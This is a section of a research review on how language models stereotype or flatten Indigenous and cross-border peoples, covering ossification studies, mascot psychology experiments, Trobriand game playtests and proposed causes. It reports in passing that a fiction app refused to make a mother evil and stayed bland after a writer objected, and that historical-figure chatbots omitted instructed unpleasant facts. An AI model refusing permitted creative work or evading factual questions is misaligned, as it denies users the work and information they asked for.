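The stories so far in this section all date from 2023. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) tested newer models on nine peoples who live on both sides of China's border with mainland South-East Asia, including the Wa, the Lahu, the Miao (called Hmong in other countries) and the Hani (related to the Akha across the border). China classifies them as minority nationalities, but some, such as the Akha and the Hmong, organise as Indigenous peoples in Thailand.

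Sun and colleagues looked for what they call identity ossification, in which a model turns an identity that crosses borders into a fixed part of one nation. The lead author compiled a reference card for each people from ethnographic, historical and linguistic sources, and reviewers with ties to the community or expertise in the region checked it. The researchers then asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven open questions about each people in both English and Chinese. They also asked separate yes-or-no questions about the same cross-border connections.

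An AI judge scored each open answer from 1 to 3 on four aspects, such as whether it covered the people's life across the border and whether it was organised around the people or a state. One human annotator per people scored 16 of the same answers. The judge and the annotators agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.75 where 1 is perfect, but a single annotator can't represent the range of opinion among several million Hmong.

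Sun and colleagues found ossification in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. The models often told a one-nation story even when they had correctly answered the yes-or-no question about the cross-border connection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same mismatch. Similarly, in TALES-QA, models could often answer questions about details they had got wrong in their stories.

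The ossified answers also made these peoples secondary characters, but in the story of a state. None portrayed them as noble savages living outside time in harmony with nature. Some presented a people mainly as one of China's official nationalities and mentioned relatives abroad as an afterthought. Others used the language of government minority policy instead of describing the culture, or answered a question about identity with a registration category.

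The experiment used explanatory questions instead of requests for fiction, so we can't use it to judge whether recent models still cast Inuit characters as patients. The results show that the choice of peoples and languages matters, because Sun and colleagues would have missed most of what they found if they had asked only about "China" or only in English. Other work with named peoples includes Māori research on debiasing, covered in the section on remedies.

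### What stereotyped images do to Native American students

A flattering stereotype can hurt the people it depicts, according to experiments with images made by humans. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses*, Fryberg, Markus and colleagues (2008) showed Native American students either Chief Wahoo, the grinning cartoon mascot that the Cleveland Indians baseball team then used, Disney's Pocahontas, or a short list of bleak statistics about school dropout, suicide and alcoholism. The first three experiments took place on three different reservations, and what each student saw was chosen at random.

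| Participants and measure | Chief Wahoo | Pocahontas | Negative statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 high school students: share of word associations that were positive | 80% | 82% | 8% |
| 71 high school students: self-esteem compared with students who saw none of the three | −1.34 | −1.23 | −0.76 |
| 150 high school students: regard for their community compared with students who saw none of the three | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.44 |

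The last two rows are in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The students mostly had pleasant associations with the mascot and the princess, but both images lowered their self-esteem, apparently more than the statistics did. The effects of the statistics were only marginally significant.

Before seeing an image, the students read that most people know very little about American Indians beyond such portrayals. This sentence may have caused some of the harm, because it is discouraging for a teenager to read and the comparison group did not read it.

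The fourth experiment, with 179 undergraduates at a mostly Native American university, partly answers the objection. Some students saw one of three mascots, and others saw an advertisement for the American Indian College Fund showing a young Native woman in front of microscopes. Both groups answered the same two questions about the image's influence, then wrote down at least four things they expected to be true of themselves in a year.

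Students who had seen a mascot mentioned work and study less often than a comparison group, by 0.56 to 0.79 standard deviations. The advertisement had no such effect, so the questions alone can't explain the difference. But the students rated the mascots' influence no worse than the advertisement's. A developer who only asked Native American readers whether they minded a story might therefore miss an effect on them.

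Fryberg and colleagues blame the harm done by images of chiefs and princesses more on the shortage of other images than on their content. If people rarely see Native Americans as doctors, plumbers or students, each chief or princess reminds Native students how little others expect of them. On this account, a story about a dreamcatcher does little harm to a reader who also meets Native American dentists in fiction. It would do more harm coming from a model that rarely gives Native American characters any other kind of role. The researchers suggest either getting rid of Native American mascots or creating a much wider range of images.

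The groups were small, with 71 students spread over four conditions in the second experiment, and the researchers measured only immediate effects. Later research on mascots has found similar effects. Estus reported in Indian Country Today that Laurel Davis-Delano, Joseph Gone and Stephanie Fryberg had reviewed the psychological studies and linked mascots to stress, depression and lower self-esteem among Native Americans. Native scholars have led much of this work, including Gone, who is Aaniiih-Gros Ventre, and Fryberg, who is Tulalip. Fryberg also worked on the original experiments, so the review is not independent of them.

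### Omission, and the missing test of AI-written text

Psychologists know less about what happens when a group doesn't appear at all. Fryberg and Eason describe the direct evidence on omission as newer than the evidence on misrepresentation. The effect of omission could not be measured in the mascot experiments because the students who saw no image were the comparison group. Those students did better than the ones who saw a mascot. Any harm from omission presumably builds up over years in which a group is missing from books, films and lessons, which is hard to reproduce in a classroom experiment.

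In a survey of more than 6,000 Native American adults, 77% felt that the average American thinks there are no "real" Native people left. Fryberg and Eason also cite research linking the feeling that one's group is left out to anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and lower life satisfaction. The link could run in either direction, since people who are already depressed may be more likely to notice when their group is left out.

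Applying this research to language models requires a further inference, because thousands of people see the same mascot together, whereas a chatbot writes a story for one person, who may forget it within minutes. But a student who uses a chatbot every day could read far more stories than a team has mascots. *Laissez-Faire Harms* and the follow-up by Vassel and colleagues both argue that AI-written stereotypes are likely to harm readers, but neither tested the stories on readers. They rely on earlier psychology research, including studies of priming, the idea that brief exposure to certain words changes how people behave. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the best-known priming results.

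Vassel and colleagues call for research on how AI-written stereotypes affect the people who read them. Researchers could easily adapt the fourth mascot experiment by giving Native American students no story, the story about Dale, or a story about a Native American dentist with a difficult landlord, and then asking the students what they expect to be doing next year.

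## What players and writers noticed in use

Researchers have watched people play games and write scripts with language models, but nobody has yet measured how AI-written stereotypes affect the people they portray. In a playtest, people try out an unfinished game while its designers take notes. Playtests are small, often with fewer than 20 players, but they can reveal things that a batch of sampled stories can't.

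Counting lighthouses across thousands of separately generated stories shows how common they are, but not whether the second half of one long story repeats the first. In a game, the model usually receives earlier scenes along with the player's latest move, so a phrase or a mistake can return several scenes later. The player can also do something the model would not have written unasked, such as stealing a yam. Players complain about things nobody thought to ask about, which a researcher counting a preselected word such as "ancestor" could miss.

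The most relevant playtests all concern one book, Bronisław Malinowski's *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922). Malinowski, a Polish-born anthropologist, did fieldwork between 1915 and 1918 on the Trobriand Islands, now part of Papua New Guinea. His book describes the Kula, a system in which islanders make long and dangerous canoe voyages to exchange shell necklaces and armbands. Michael Hoffmann, who trained in computer science and anthropology, has led two attempts to turn the book into a game.

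### Three text games built with GPT-3.5

The first attempt is now history, because its model is long out of date. Hoffmann, Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Malinowski in the Age of AI*, did not give GPT-3.5 the book. They asked ChatGPT to describe it, had an anthropologist confirm that the description was correct, and then relied on whatever the model had learned in training. They built three games:

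- **The author:** the player questions Malinowski and earns a point for each question.
- **The field:** the player is Malinowski, and each scene ends with three choices and a space to type a fourth.
- **The supervisor:** the player is Malinowski's mentor, Charles Seligman, who reads a short report on each day of fieldwork and decides what Malinowski should do next.

Three senior anthropologists from European universities played each game for up to ten minutes and said aloud what they were thinking. They rated the experience 3 out of 5 for the first game and 4 for the other two, and rated learning 3 for all three.

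All three testers wanted more ethnographic detail, though they found it hard to say what was missing. One asked for fuller descriptions of rituals and another for more about the objects in the scenes. The field game's prompt called for a "richly detailed" story full of sensory description, and one tester enjoyed the atmosphere. But a model can write a vivid beach scene without the specific information about the Trobriand Islands that it would need to describe a Kula exchange.

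One tester also objected that Malinowski "spoke as if it were in the 2020s", although the model had been prompted to copy his tone and vocabulary. The GPT-4 story with the barter economy in Kathmandu made the opposite mistake, placing a modern city in the past. Getting the period wrong is not always a sign that a model is portraying a people as backward, since in Malinowski's case it made a European sound too modern.

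Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the answers became monotonous after a number of turns. They don't report how many turns this took or which phrases were repeated, so the finding is hard to compare with others. To fix the problem, they proposed a counter that would give the model a different prompt after a set number of turns.

The researchers asked the testers to point out false information as they played. Afterwards, all three declined to rate the games' accuracy because they had not read the book recently enough. If three professional anthropologists can't check a game about one of the most famous books in their field from memory, a student is unlikely to manage it. One tester suggested making the checking an exercise, and the researchers designed a version in which one student plays while another looks for errors with the book open.

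### Cricket on the beach

When the researchers tested the field game themselves, the model suggested after several rounds that Malinowski relax on the beach, where he came across Trobriand Islanders playing cricket. The book never describes cricket, so the researchers assumed the model had made the scene up.

Other anthropologists corrected them by pointing to the islanders' own version of cricket, which has dances, chants and magic and served as a substitute for fighting between hostile groups. The documentary *Trobriand Cricket* made it famous among anthropologists in the 1970s. A Methodist missionary had brought cricket to the islands in about 1903, more than a decade before Malinowski arrived, so Malinowski could have seen a match.

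Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 had drawn on other writing about the islands. They are probably right, but they didn't trace the source, and a model that only associated British colonies with cricket could have written the same scene by chance. Dancing teams with dozens of players, rather than two quiet teams of eleven, would suggest that the model had drawn on accounts of the Trobriand game, but the published account mentions only that the islanders were playing.

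The scene violated the prompt's instruction to base everything on the book, but it portrayed the islands better than most of what the testers complained about. A checker using only *Argonauts* would have deleted one of the few scenes in which the islanders did something a stranger would not expect.

### How Malinowski's Lens works

For the next game, the team gave the model the book. In *Malinowski's Lens*, the player is again Malinowski, but the scenes now have pictures. Hoffmann, John and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Malinowski's Lens*, describe a form of retrieval-augmented generation that works as follows:

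1. Before play begins, a program converts the text of *Argonauts* into embeddings and stores them in a database.
2. The player chooses one of three actions or types a different one, and the program looks for the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. GPT-4o receives these passages along with instructions, and writes the next scene and three new choices.
4. The program condenses the scene into a prompt for the image generator DALL-E 3, which draws it in the style of an adventure game from the early 1990s.

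Each turn takes 40 to 50 seconds to load. Meanwhile, Trobriand words drift across the screen, and the player can click on them to learn what they mean. After collecting four cultural items, such as artefacts, the player returns to the university to answer ten questions from a sceptical colleague.

Four anthropologists and ten people with little or no knowledge of anthropology tested the game. Each session had a five-minute introduction, 30 minutes of play, a ten-minute quiz, and 15 minutes for a questionnaire and an interview. All the testers were highly educated, and six of the ten lay testers worked in engineering or computing, so they may have been quicker than most people to suspect the software when something looked odd.

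The lay testers got an average of 7.5 quiz questions right. But a language model wrote the questions, mostly about things the testers had just seen in the game, so the score measures how well they remembered the game. A tester who had learned something false about the Trobriand Islands could have scored just as well.

When asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use the game, the lay testers averaged 6.4 and the anthropologists 4.25. Hoffmann told The Killscreen Podcast that anthropologists are the harshest critics of such games because they know the text so well, whereas engineers are surprised by the world they discover. If so, players' enthusiasm is poor evidence of accuracy. But there were only four anthropologists, so the gap could also reflect taste. One of them found the game intriguing but not fun, because it gave the player too little freedom.

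Repetition came up again when one lay tester, a French speaker, got stuck in a sequence that repeated itself for two days of game time. The tester called it *piétiner sur place*, or marching on the spot. Reviewing scenes individually would not have revealed this, since each might have been fine by itself.

Three testers tried to get cultural items without earning them. One asked for a *mwali*, the shell armband of the Kula, another asked for a coconut, and the third proposed to "rob the yam and run away". Hoffmann and colleagues treat these as attempted shortcuts, but the theft is also a good test of characterisation. A Trobriand gardener who loses a yam to an anthropologist ought to be angry, and one who only smiles and offers a proverb would fit the noble savage stereotype. The paper doesn't report how anyone on the island reacted.

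### Islanders in silhouette

The team instructed DALL-E 3 to draw Malinowski in full detail and the islanders as dark silhouettes, to avoid misrepresenting the islanders with an image generator trained mostly on Western material. Hoffmann explained on the podcast that such generators are trained on plenty of pictures from the United States and China but few from the Trobriand Islands. Silhouettes prevent wrong faces and meaningless body paint, but the image can still show the wrong kind of house.

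The obvious objection is that only the European has a face. In the story about the Inuit elder, too, we learn what the doctor thinks, while the patient only smiles. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the whole game takes the anthropologist's point of view, which risks making a colonial way of looking seem normal.

*Playing the Monograph* (Hoffmann, John and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper on the same game, calls the silhouettes a "deliberate provocation" that makes the inequality between the anthropologist and his subjects visible, but says explicitly that they do not solve the ethical problem. It also reports that players considered the silhouettes appropriate and fitting, which suggests the provocation was mild. One tester was intrigued by them. Trobriand Islanders are the ones to judge whether drawing them without faces is respectful, and none took part.

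### Pictures that "always included diversity"

Two of the lay testers said the pictures always included diversity, and complained that they sometimes departed from Trobriand culture. The interviewers asked which visual choices had helped the players understand the culture, and none of their questions mentioned diversity, so the players seem to have raised the subject themselves.

The complaint was about DALL-E 3's images, not GPT-4o's text. The paper's one-sentence summary of it is vague and gives no example or count of the pictures. If the islanders were silhouettes, it's unclear what the players saw as diverse. DALL-E 3 may sometimes have ignored the instruction and drawn faces, or the players may have meant clothes or buildings. Neither player knew much about anthropology, so they may have noticed that the pictures didn't match the text beside them, rather than the islands themselves.

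In a footnote, Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is a diversity filter in DALL-E 3, triggered by certain words in the prompt. They cite Baum and Villasenor and say the matter needs further investigation. The guess is reasonable, since OpenAI did give DALL-E 3 hidden instructions about diversity (the next section explains how image systems add variety). But Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test it, for example by sending the same prompts with and without the word "islanders". The complaint does not appear in the 2026 paper.

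### A harmonious island

Another lay tester said, "I thought that relationships between people were much more violent", and after playing he pictured people "living harmoniously" in a peaceful place. He liked the game so much that he planned to buy the book.

Part of this impression may be accurate. The colonial government had ended warfare on the islands before Malinowski arrived, and the Kula depends on trust between partners. The game may even have corrected a stereotype of violent islanders. But *Argonauts* also describes sorcery, flying witches and bitter quarrels over gifts, so a player who met only peaceful villagers missed much of what is in the book.

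Two remarks by another tester suggest a similar picture. He pointed out that the sun was always shining in the images, although "it must have rained sometimes". He was also curious about life in a "world without technology", although the Trobriand Islanders in the book build canoes that cross open sea. He spoke of them in the present tense, but the game is set during the First World War.

Several things could have made the island look idyllic. Malinowski chose what to write about. On the podcast, Hoffmann called such a game a "double translation" because it adapts a book that is already one man's view of a society. The retrieval program selected only some passages, GPT-4o turned them into scenes following instructions that included teaching goals, and DALL-E 3 produced sunny images. No test separated the model's influence from the book's.

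*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) compares two versions of a game about a student who organises a campus festival, one with scripted characters and one with characters run mainly by GPT-4.1-mini. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that among 130 players randomly assigned one version each, those who typed freely and got generated replies felt more in control but found the game harder to use and trusted it less. Overall enjoyment did not differ significantly.

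Even that comparison changed two things at once, since players of the scripted version also chose from fixed options instead of typing. It also measured how the game felt, not how it portrayed anyone. But the same design would suit the Trobriand game, with half the players reading scenes by GPT-4o and the other half reading scenes an anthropologist had written from the same passages. If only the first group described the islanders as harmonious, the model would be the likely cause. Cost was hardly an obstacle, since the text and images for the whole playtest cost about €10, though the anthropologist's fee would presumably be higher.

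### Playing without Trobriand Islanders

Hoffmann and colleagues say the game's most significant limitation is that no Indigenous people helped make it. No Trobriand Islander tested it either. The anthropologists could compare the scenes with the book, and one of them warned that some expressions GPT-4o had correctly taken from it needed explaining in their colonial context. The team then added an introduction, which this anthropologist approved. That approval was not a fact-check, because the introduction, as the paper summarises it, says that Malinowski arrived on the islands in 1914 and spent four years there, while the paper itself dates the fieldwork to 1915–1918.

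Members of the five African communities in the study of diabetes stories had a more useful role, because they could judge each story frame by frame on a platform that Ochieng and colleagues built. The same method would work for a game, since each turn has one picture and one short text. It would show where a scene went wrong, which an interview after half an hour of play often can't.

Inviting Trobriand players would raise a problem of data sovereignty, the principle that a community should own its data and decide how others use it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), about designing AI auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, discusses this principle. Hoffmann's team published every log of the 2024 games online, after telling the players. That did no harm when the players were European professors. But a Trobriand gardener who corrected a scene by typing in the right spell would be publishing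 it, and families on the islands own and inherit their magic.

In earlier games, communities have helped with more than testing. On the podcast, Hoffmann named *Never Alone* (2014), a game about an Iñupiaq girl and a fox. It was written by hand, and its developers made it with Iñupiat in Alaska, who were involved before there was a draft to correct.

### Writers who asked for a different character

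Writing tools provide another kind of evidence, because a writer who dislikes a character can ask for a change and see the result. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) invited 25 writers to three-hour sessions for *Fabula*, their paper on a Google DeepMind app for fiction writers. The writers spent the first 90 minutes learning about and using the app, then filled in a survey and talked for an hour as a group. The app ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time, which newer Gemini models have since replaced.

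One writer, a comedian and playwright with ties to Kazakhstan and the UK, wanted an older female character to be sassy, like many Central Asian women the writer knew, but the app "kept trying to make it very bland". The writer also asked for a Muslim character and got a "generic Muslim name, but then nothing else was added to the story".

The second complaint describes templated localization in a single edit. The writer had asked for a Muslim character and evidently expected the change to matter, but Fabula changed only the name. A name is sometimes enough. In a story about a broken boiler, a plumber's religion may never come up, and a prayer mat in the van would be one more inserted marker. But the app could clearly make large changes, since other writers found that adding one character disrupted the whole plot, so it is telling that it changed so little here.

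The writer blamed the blandness on a fear of offending, which may be right. But another participant said that the app refused to make a mother evil, and the mother's nationality isn't mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have softened older women in general. Only repeating the writer's request without "Central Asian" would show whether it softened this woman more. The blandness also came back after the writer had objected to it, which researchers can't see when they collect only one story per prompt.

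Several writers also noticed the model's defaults when they didn't specify a character's background. One found that the characters were white and middle-class, and another that the first choice was always white and cisgender. A third deliberately avoided describing a character and kept getting a white man in his forties. This is markedness, the reverse of the diversity reflex. These writers were well placed to notice if the model often added variety they hadn't requested, but the paper reports no such complaint.

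The sessions have weaknesses that the Trobriand playtests don't. The discussion leader asked whether any output had been culturally inappropriate, so we can't tell from the complaints what the writers would have mentioned unprompted. Google DeepMind researchers developed the app, ran most of the sessions and analysed the comments, though they published plenty of criticism. Both complaints about the Central Asian and Muslim characters seem to come from the same person. Eighteen of the 25 writers had ties to the UK. The participant list gives countries but not peoples, so we don't know whether any of the writers were Indigenous.

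In separate interviews, Mirowski and colleagues asked 18 experts about the app's design. Some warned that non-Western storytelling could end up as decoration on a Western structure. A professor of literature contrasted Aristotle, who stresses cause and effect, with the *Nāṭya Shāstra*, an ancient Sanskrit treatise on drama that approaches plot through emotion. The professor also said that South Asian stories tend to put more weight on events, and Western ones more on characters' inner lives.

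This judgement was about the design, not finished stories. The developers had deliberately avoided imposing a fixed plot such as the hero's journey, but the app plans every story in scenes and smaller units called beats, and it instructs the model to give each important character in a scene an objective, something at stake and an obstacle. A writer who wanted a *dastan*, one of the long adventure romances of Persian and Urdu tradition, would get a plan built the same way.

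## Why models write this way

Fabula plans every story in scenes and beats because its developers designed it that way, but most of the habits in the earlier sections have no such obvious cause. The commonly suspected causes are training text, the wording of the prompt, preference tuning, and companies' deliberate attempts to add diversity. These act at different stages, and one story could show the effects of all four.

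### Text written by outsiders

Text that names a people is often written by outsiders. A Samoan reviewing an outboard motor online, for example, has no reason to mention being Samoan, but a travel writer, missionary or colonial official writing about Samoa names the people repeatedly. A model learns from this text which words tend to follow the name, so when the name appears in a prompt, the model continues roughly as those outsiders would have.

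If this account is right, a model that speaks for a group should sound more like outsiders imagining the group than like its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then had four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answer 100 times for each identity, with instructions to speak from the perspective of, for example, an Asian person living in America.

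Wang and colleagues removed words such as "Asian person" from the answers and compared the rest using six measures of similarity. Testing four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to be a member of the group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues single out only these three identities on this question. GPT-4's answer to a question about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, even mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

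The result for White people seems odd because models usually treat them as the default. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so the people who write about "White people" are often not White. If so, the effect depends on who uses the label rather than on how disadvantaged the group is. It could be strong for the Trobriand Islanders, whom most English readers know through anthropologists, and weaker for Māori, who have written a great deal about being Māori. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 16 identities was Indigenous and all the participants were in the United States.

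A second experiment supports the idea that labels are the problem. People's names often appear beside text they wrote, so a name should lead a model towards writing by members of that person's group. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names made less difference for White men and women.

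Training on outsiders' writing could also give a model an outsider's point of view. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models, all now old, write interview scripts between a reporter and a local person in ten countries. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The table shows the share of scripts in which the reporter sounded like an outsider, for three of the models and six of the countries.

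| Country | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| India | 50.9% | 39.5% | 18.9% |
| China | 42.2% | 48.9% | 44.8% |
| Russia | 61.5% | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| Mexico | 57.3% | 62.9% | 60.3% |
| Papua New Guinea | 72.5% | 94.0% | 86.6% |

The words most typical of the scripts for Papua New Guinea included "feathers", "headdresses", "tribes" and "ceremonial", while those for the United States included "inclusion" and "individualism". The language of writing about a country may matter as much as the amount. Russians, for example, have written a great deal about themselves, but mostly in Russian, and English writing about Russia comes largely from foreigners. An outsider's stance is not always a fault, however, since a reporter who interviews someone in Papua New Guinea in English may well be a visitor.

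Wan and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked information. In a preliminary test, they gave GPT-4o the five most relevant documents from a small collection taken from Wikipedia or Reddit, and this did not help. The result is evidence against a lack of information as the cause, but outsiders' writing could still be the cause, because outsiders wrote a lot of the text on English Wikipedia and Reddit. Documents by people in Papua New Guinea would have been a better test.

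Their other hypothesis was that models don't apply the standards of a fair interview unless the prompt states them. Adding such standards to the prompt narrowed the gap between countries, but mostly by making the reporter an outsider more often everywhere. In a smaller sample of GPT-4o's scripts, the share with an outsider's stance rose from 0% to 49% for the United States and from 43% to 77% for China. Instructions can therefore change the reporter's stance, but this doesn't show that their absence caused the original difference.

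### An identity in the prompt

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation usually mention only what is relevant. If a customer tells a mechanic "I'm Samoan, and my boat engine won't start", the mechanic will wonder what being Samoan has to do with it. Training a model to follow instructions can similarly lead it to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant. It may then add siapo (bark cloth), elders and the sea so that the text visibly reflects the word "Samoan".

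*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) tests this by mentioning the identity only as background to requests that have nothing to do with culture. The researchers wrote 24 prompts, such as "Write me a short story about a boy and his kite" and a request to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old. They translated the prompts into Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish, and sent each version with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Five models, including GPT-4o, answered each prompt 30 times.

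Across the languages as a whole, the added sentence made every model's answers more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. In English, where the sentence named the United States, it made almost no difference for four of the five models.

The answers also became more stereotyped. GPT-4o compared pairs of Gemma 2 9B's texts and chose the more stereotyped one or marked a tie. A higher score means that GPT-4o chose that kind of text as the more stereotyped one more often.

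| Country in the added sentence | Score without the sentence | Score with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Russia | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| France | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Turkey | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| United States | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The United States had the biggest increase, so a model can overemphasise any identity, including the one it normally leaves unmentioned. But GPT-4o may be better at recognising American clichés than Bangladeshi ones, and no one from these countries judged the texts. A few of the 24 prompts, such as the one for a local recipe, called for a location, so some of the increase was reasonable.

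A user's first name alone can change a model's answer. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests for suggestions paired with 900 names from 30 cultures, and the answers often assumed that the user's culture matched the name. Using a name is a stricter test than stating "I live in Turkey", because chatbots often have a user's name even when the user hasn't chosen to mention it.

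However, the size of the effect depends on how the model is told who the user is. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of telling seven models this, on four writing and advice tasks. The results were broadly similar, but they differed enough to change what a researcher would conclude about bias. Findings from a study that uses only names may therefore not hold for statements such as "I am from Brazil", or vice versa.

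How much naming a country changes an answer also depends on the country and the model. Miao and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found that adding "I am from China" to a neutral conversation changed Gemini 3.1's answers to subjective questions more than naming any other country did. The default answers of Qwen 32B, from a Chinese company, were closer to China than to any other country. These differences suggest that a country changes the answer more when it is further from the model's default. If models simply used every detail they received, all countries should have had about the same effect.

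That default is a problem for many users whether or not they name their culture. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 33.1% of the responses to prompts that specified no culture best fitted the United States, and 26.9% best fitted the United Kingdom. A user in Dhaka who doesn't mention Bangladesh will probably get an answer that suits Boston or London, but mentioning it risks a more stereotyped answer.

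The prompt explains when a model displays a culture, but what it displays must come from training. The word "Samoan" does not require a wise elder rather than an everyday detail such as a bus timetable. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also named a race in their prompts for White characters, and the resulting text featured hiking rather than ancestors. The prompt cannot explain the lighthouse stories either, because those prompts named no identity.

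### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a second model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the first model to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical version, the ideal result is:

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β )

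Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old behaviour.

The exponential can turn a mild preference for one kind of story into a large majority of the output. Suppose a model writes a homecoming story one time in ten, and homecoming stories score one point higher than all others. With β at 0.25, tuning multiplies their odds by exp(4), or about 55. The odds go from 1:9 to 55:9, so 86% of the stories are now about homecomings, although no rater asked for the same plot every time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact values.

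Raters also have a reason to prefer vague praise, because a rater in a hurry can see that "a rich cultural heritage" will offend nobody but can't check a specific detail such as the order in which Samoan chiefs drink *'ava*. If raters do favor vague praise, a model's text should become less varied, less specific and less openly stereotyped after preference tuning.

Testing this requires the same model before and after tuning, and such pairs exist for some models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B to study style. But a recent base model may already have some of the tuned style, because it may have been trained on web pages that tuned models wrote. The benchmark therefore relies mainly on davinci-002, an older OpenAI model with no reinforcement learning, as its example of a base model relatively free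 of such text. The benchmark covers texts in English and Czech and measures their general style, not how they portray peoples.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on cultural material, rather than preference tuning. The training brought every model's answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of real people, but made them much less varied. In the worst case, Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points in accuracy but lost 17 in diversity, leaving a diversity score of 0.5. So further training can narrow a model's answers even when it doesn't use raters' preferences and is meant to represent cultures better.

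Wang and colleagues think the narrowing begins earlier. All four models they studied gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. They attribute this to the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely words and so, in their view, favours the majority within each group.

The standard pretraining objective does not by itself require a model to flatten groups. It minimises −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*), where *p* is how often people write *y* and *q* is the probability that the model gives it. The sum is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If three in ten non-binary people use both "he" and "they", a perfect model would give that answer three times in ten. Pretraining may still flatten groups in practice, because models are imperfect and may fail to tell subgroups apart.

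The developers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the four models, had removed moralising answers from its training data, but its answers were still less varied than people's. This is evidence against safety training being the only cause. However, its training conversations came from ChatGPT, so the uniformity could have come from there.

### Stereotypes that tuning may hide

Preference tuning may also suppress stereotypes in a model's output without removing them from the model. Liu (2025) concludes this in a University of British Columbia thesis, *A bottom-up framework for cross-cultural evaluation of GPT-4o's social norm biases*. The related paper *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

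Liu and colleagues took the plots of 80 films from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. GPT-4o and 88 people from these countries wrote social rules inspired by the plots, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". Another 56 people rated the rules for their own country. These raters found GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as the human ones, except for a small gap for China, but less specific to the culture. They also judged GPT-4o's rules less stereotyped than the ones people had written about their own countries.

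Next, the researchers selected 338 of the most stereotyped rules and reversed the task. They asked GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how accurate each rule was "as someone with a Chinese cultural background", or an Indian, Iranian or American one. Chinese participants agreed moderately with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time". GPT-4o most often disagreed with it when answering as a Chinese person, but agreed strongly when the prompt mentioned no background. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors should not live alone, while the Iranian participants were divided.

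The experiment shows that GPT-4o can leave a stereotype out of its writing and still apply it in a rating. It doesn't show that preference tuning is the reason, because Liu and colleagues did not test an untuned version. They suggest two other reasons why its rules were less stereotyped: people may be relaxed about stereotyping their own group, and GPT-4o may know too little to be specific. More specific rules tended to be more stereotyped, with a correlation of 0.46, so a model that avoids detail will avoid some stereotypes. The rating task also required GPT-4o to play a Chinese person, and that kind of prompt encourages stereotyped answers.

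The paper gives four of the 338 rules as examples, but no overall figure for how often the ratings were more stereotyped than people's own. Many participants were living in English-speaking countries, so their views may differ from those of people in Tehran or Chengdu.

Chatbots that play historical figures also tend to produce pleasant generalities, even when their instructions contain unpleasant facts. In the summer of 2024, an exhibition in Bergen, Norway, included a chatbot version of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-born film star and inventor, whose parents were Jewish. It ran on GPT-4o mini with 64 instructions. One instruction was to mention that her parents had opposed her first marriage because of the husband's links to Mussolini and Hitler.

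Unless the user asked very precise questions, the chatbot mentioned only "a difficult marriage" and left out Nazism and her Jewish ancestry. When its developer asked about her heritage, the chatbot called it "one of culture and resilience". The developer banned words such as "tapestry" and "delve", but the model followed only some of the instructions. A SchoolAI chatbot playing Anne Frank was similarly evasive. When asked who was responsible for her death, it recommended learning from the past instead of focusing on blame.

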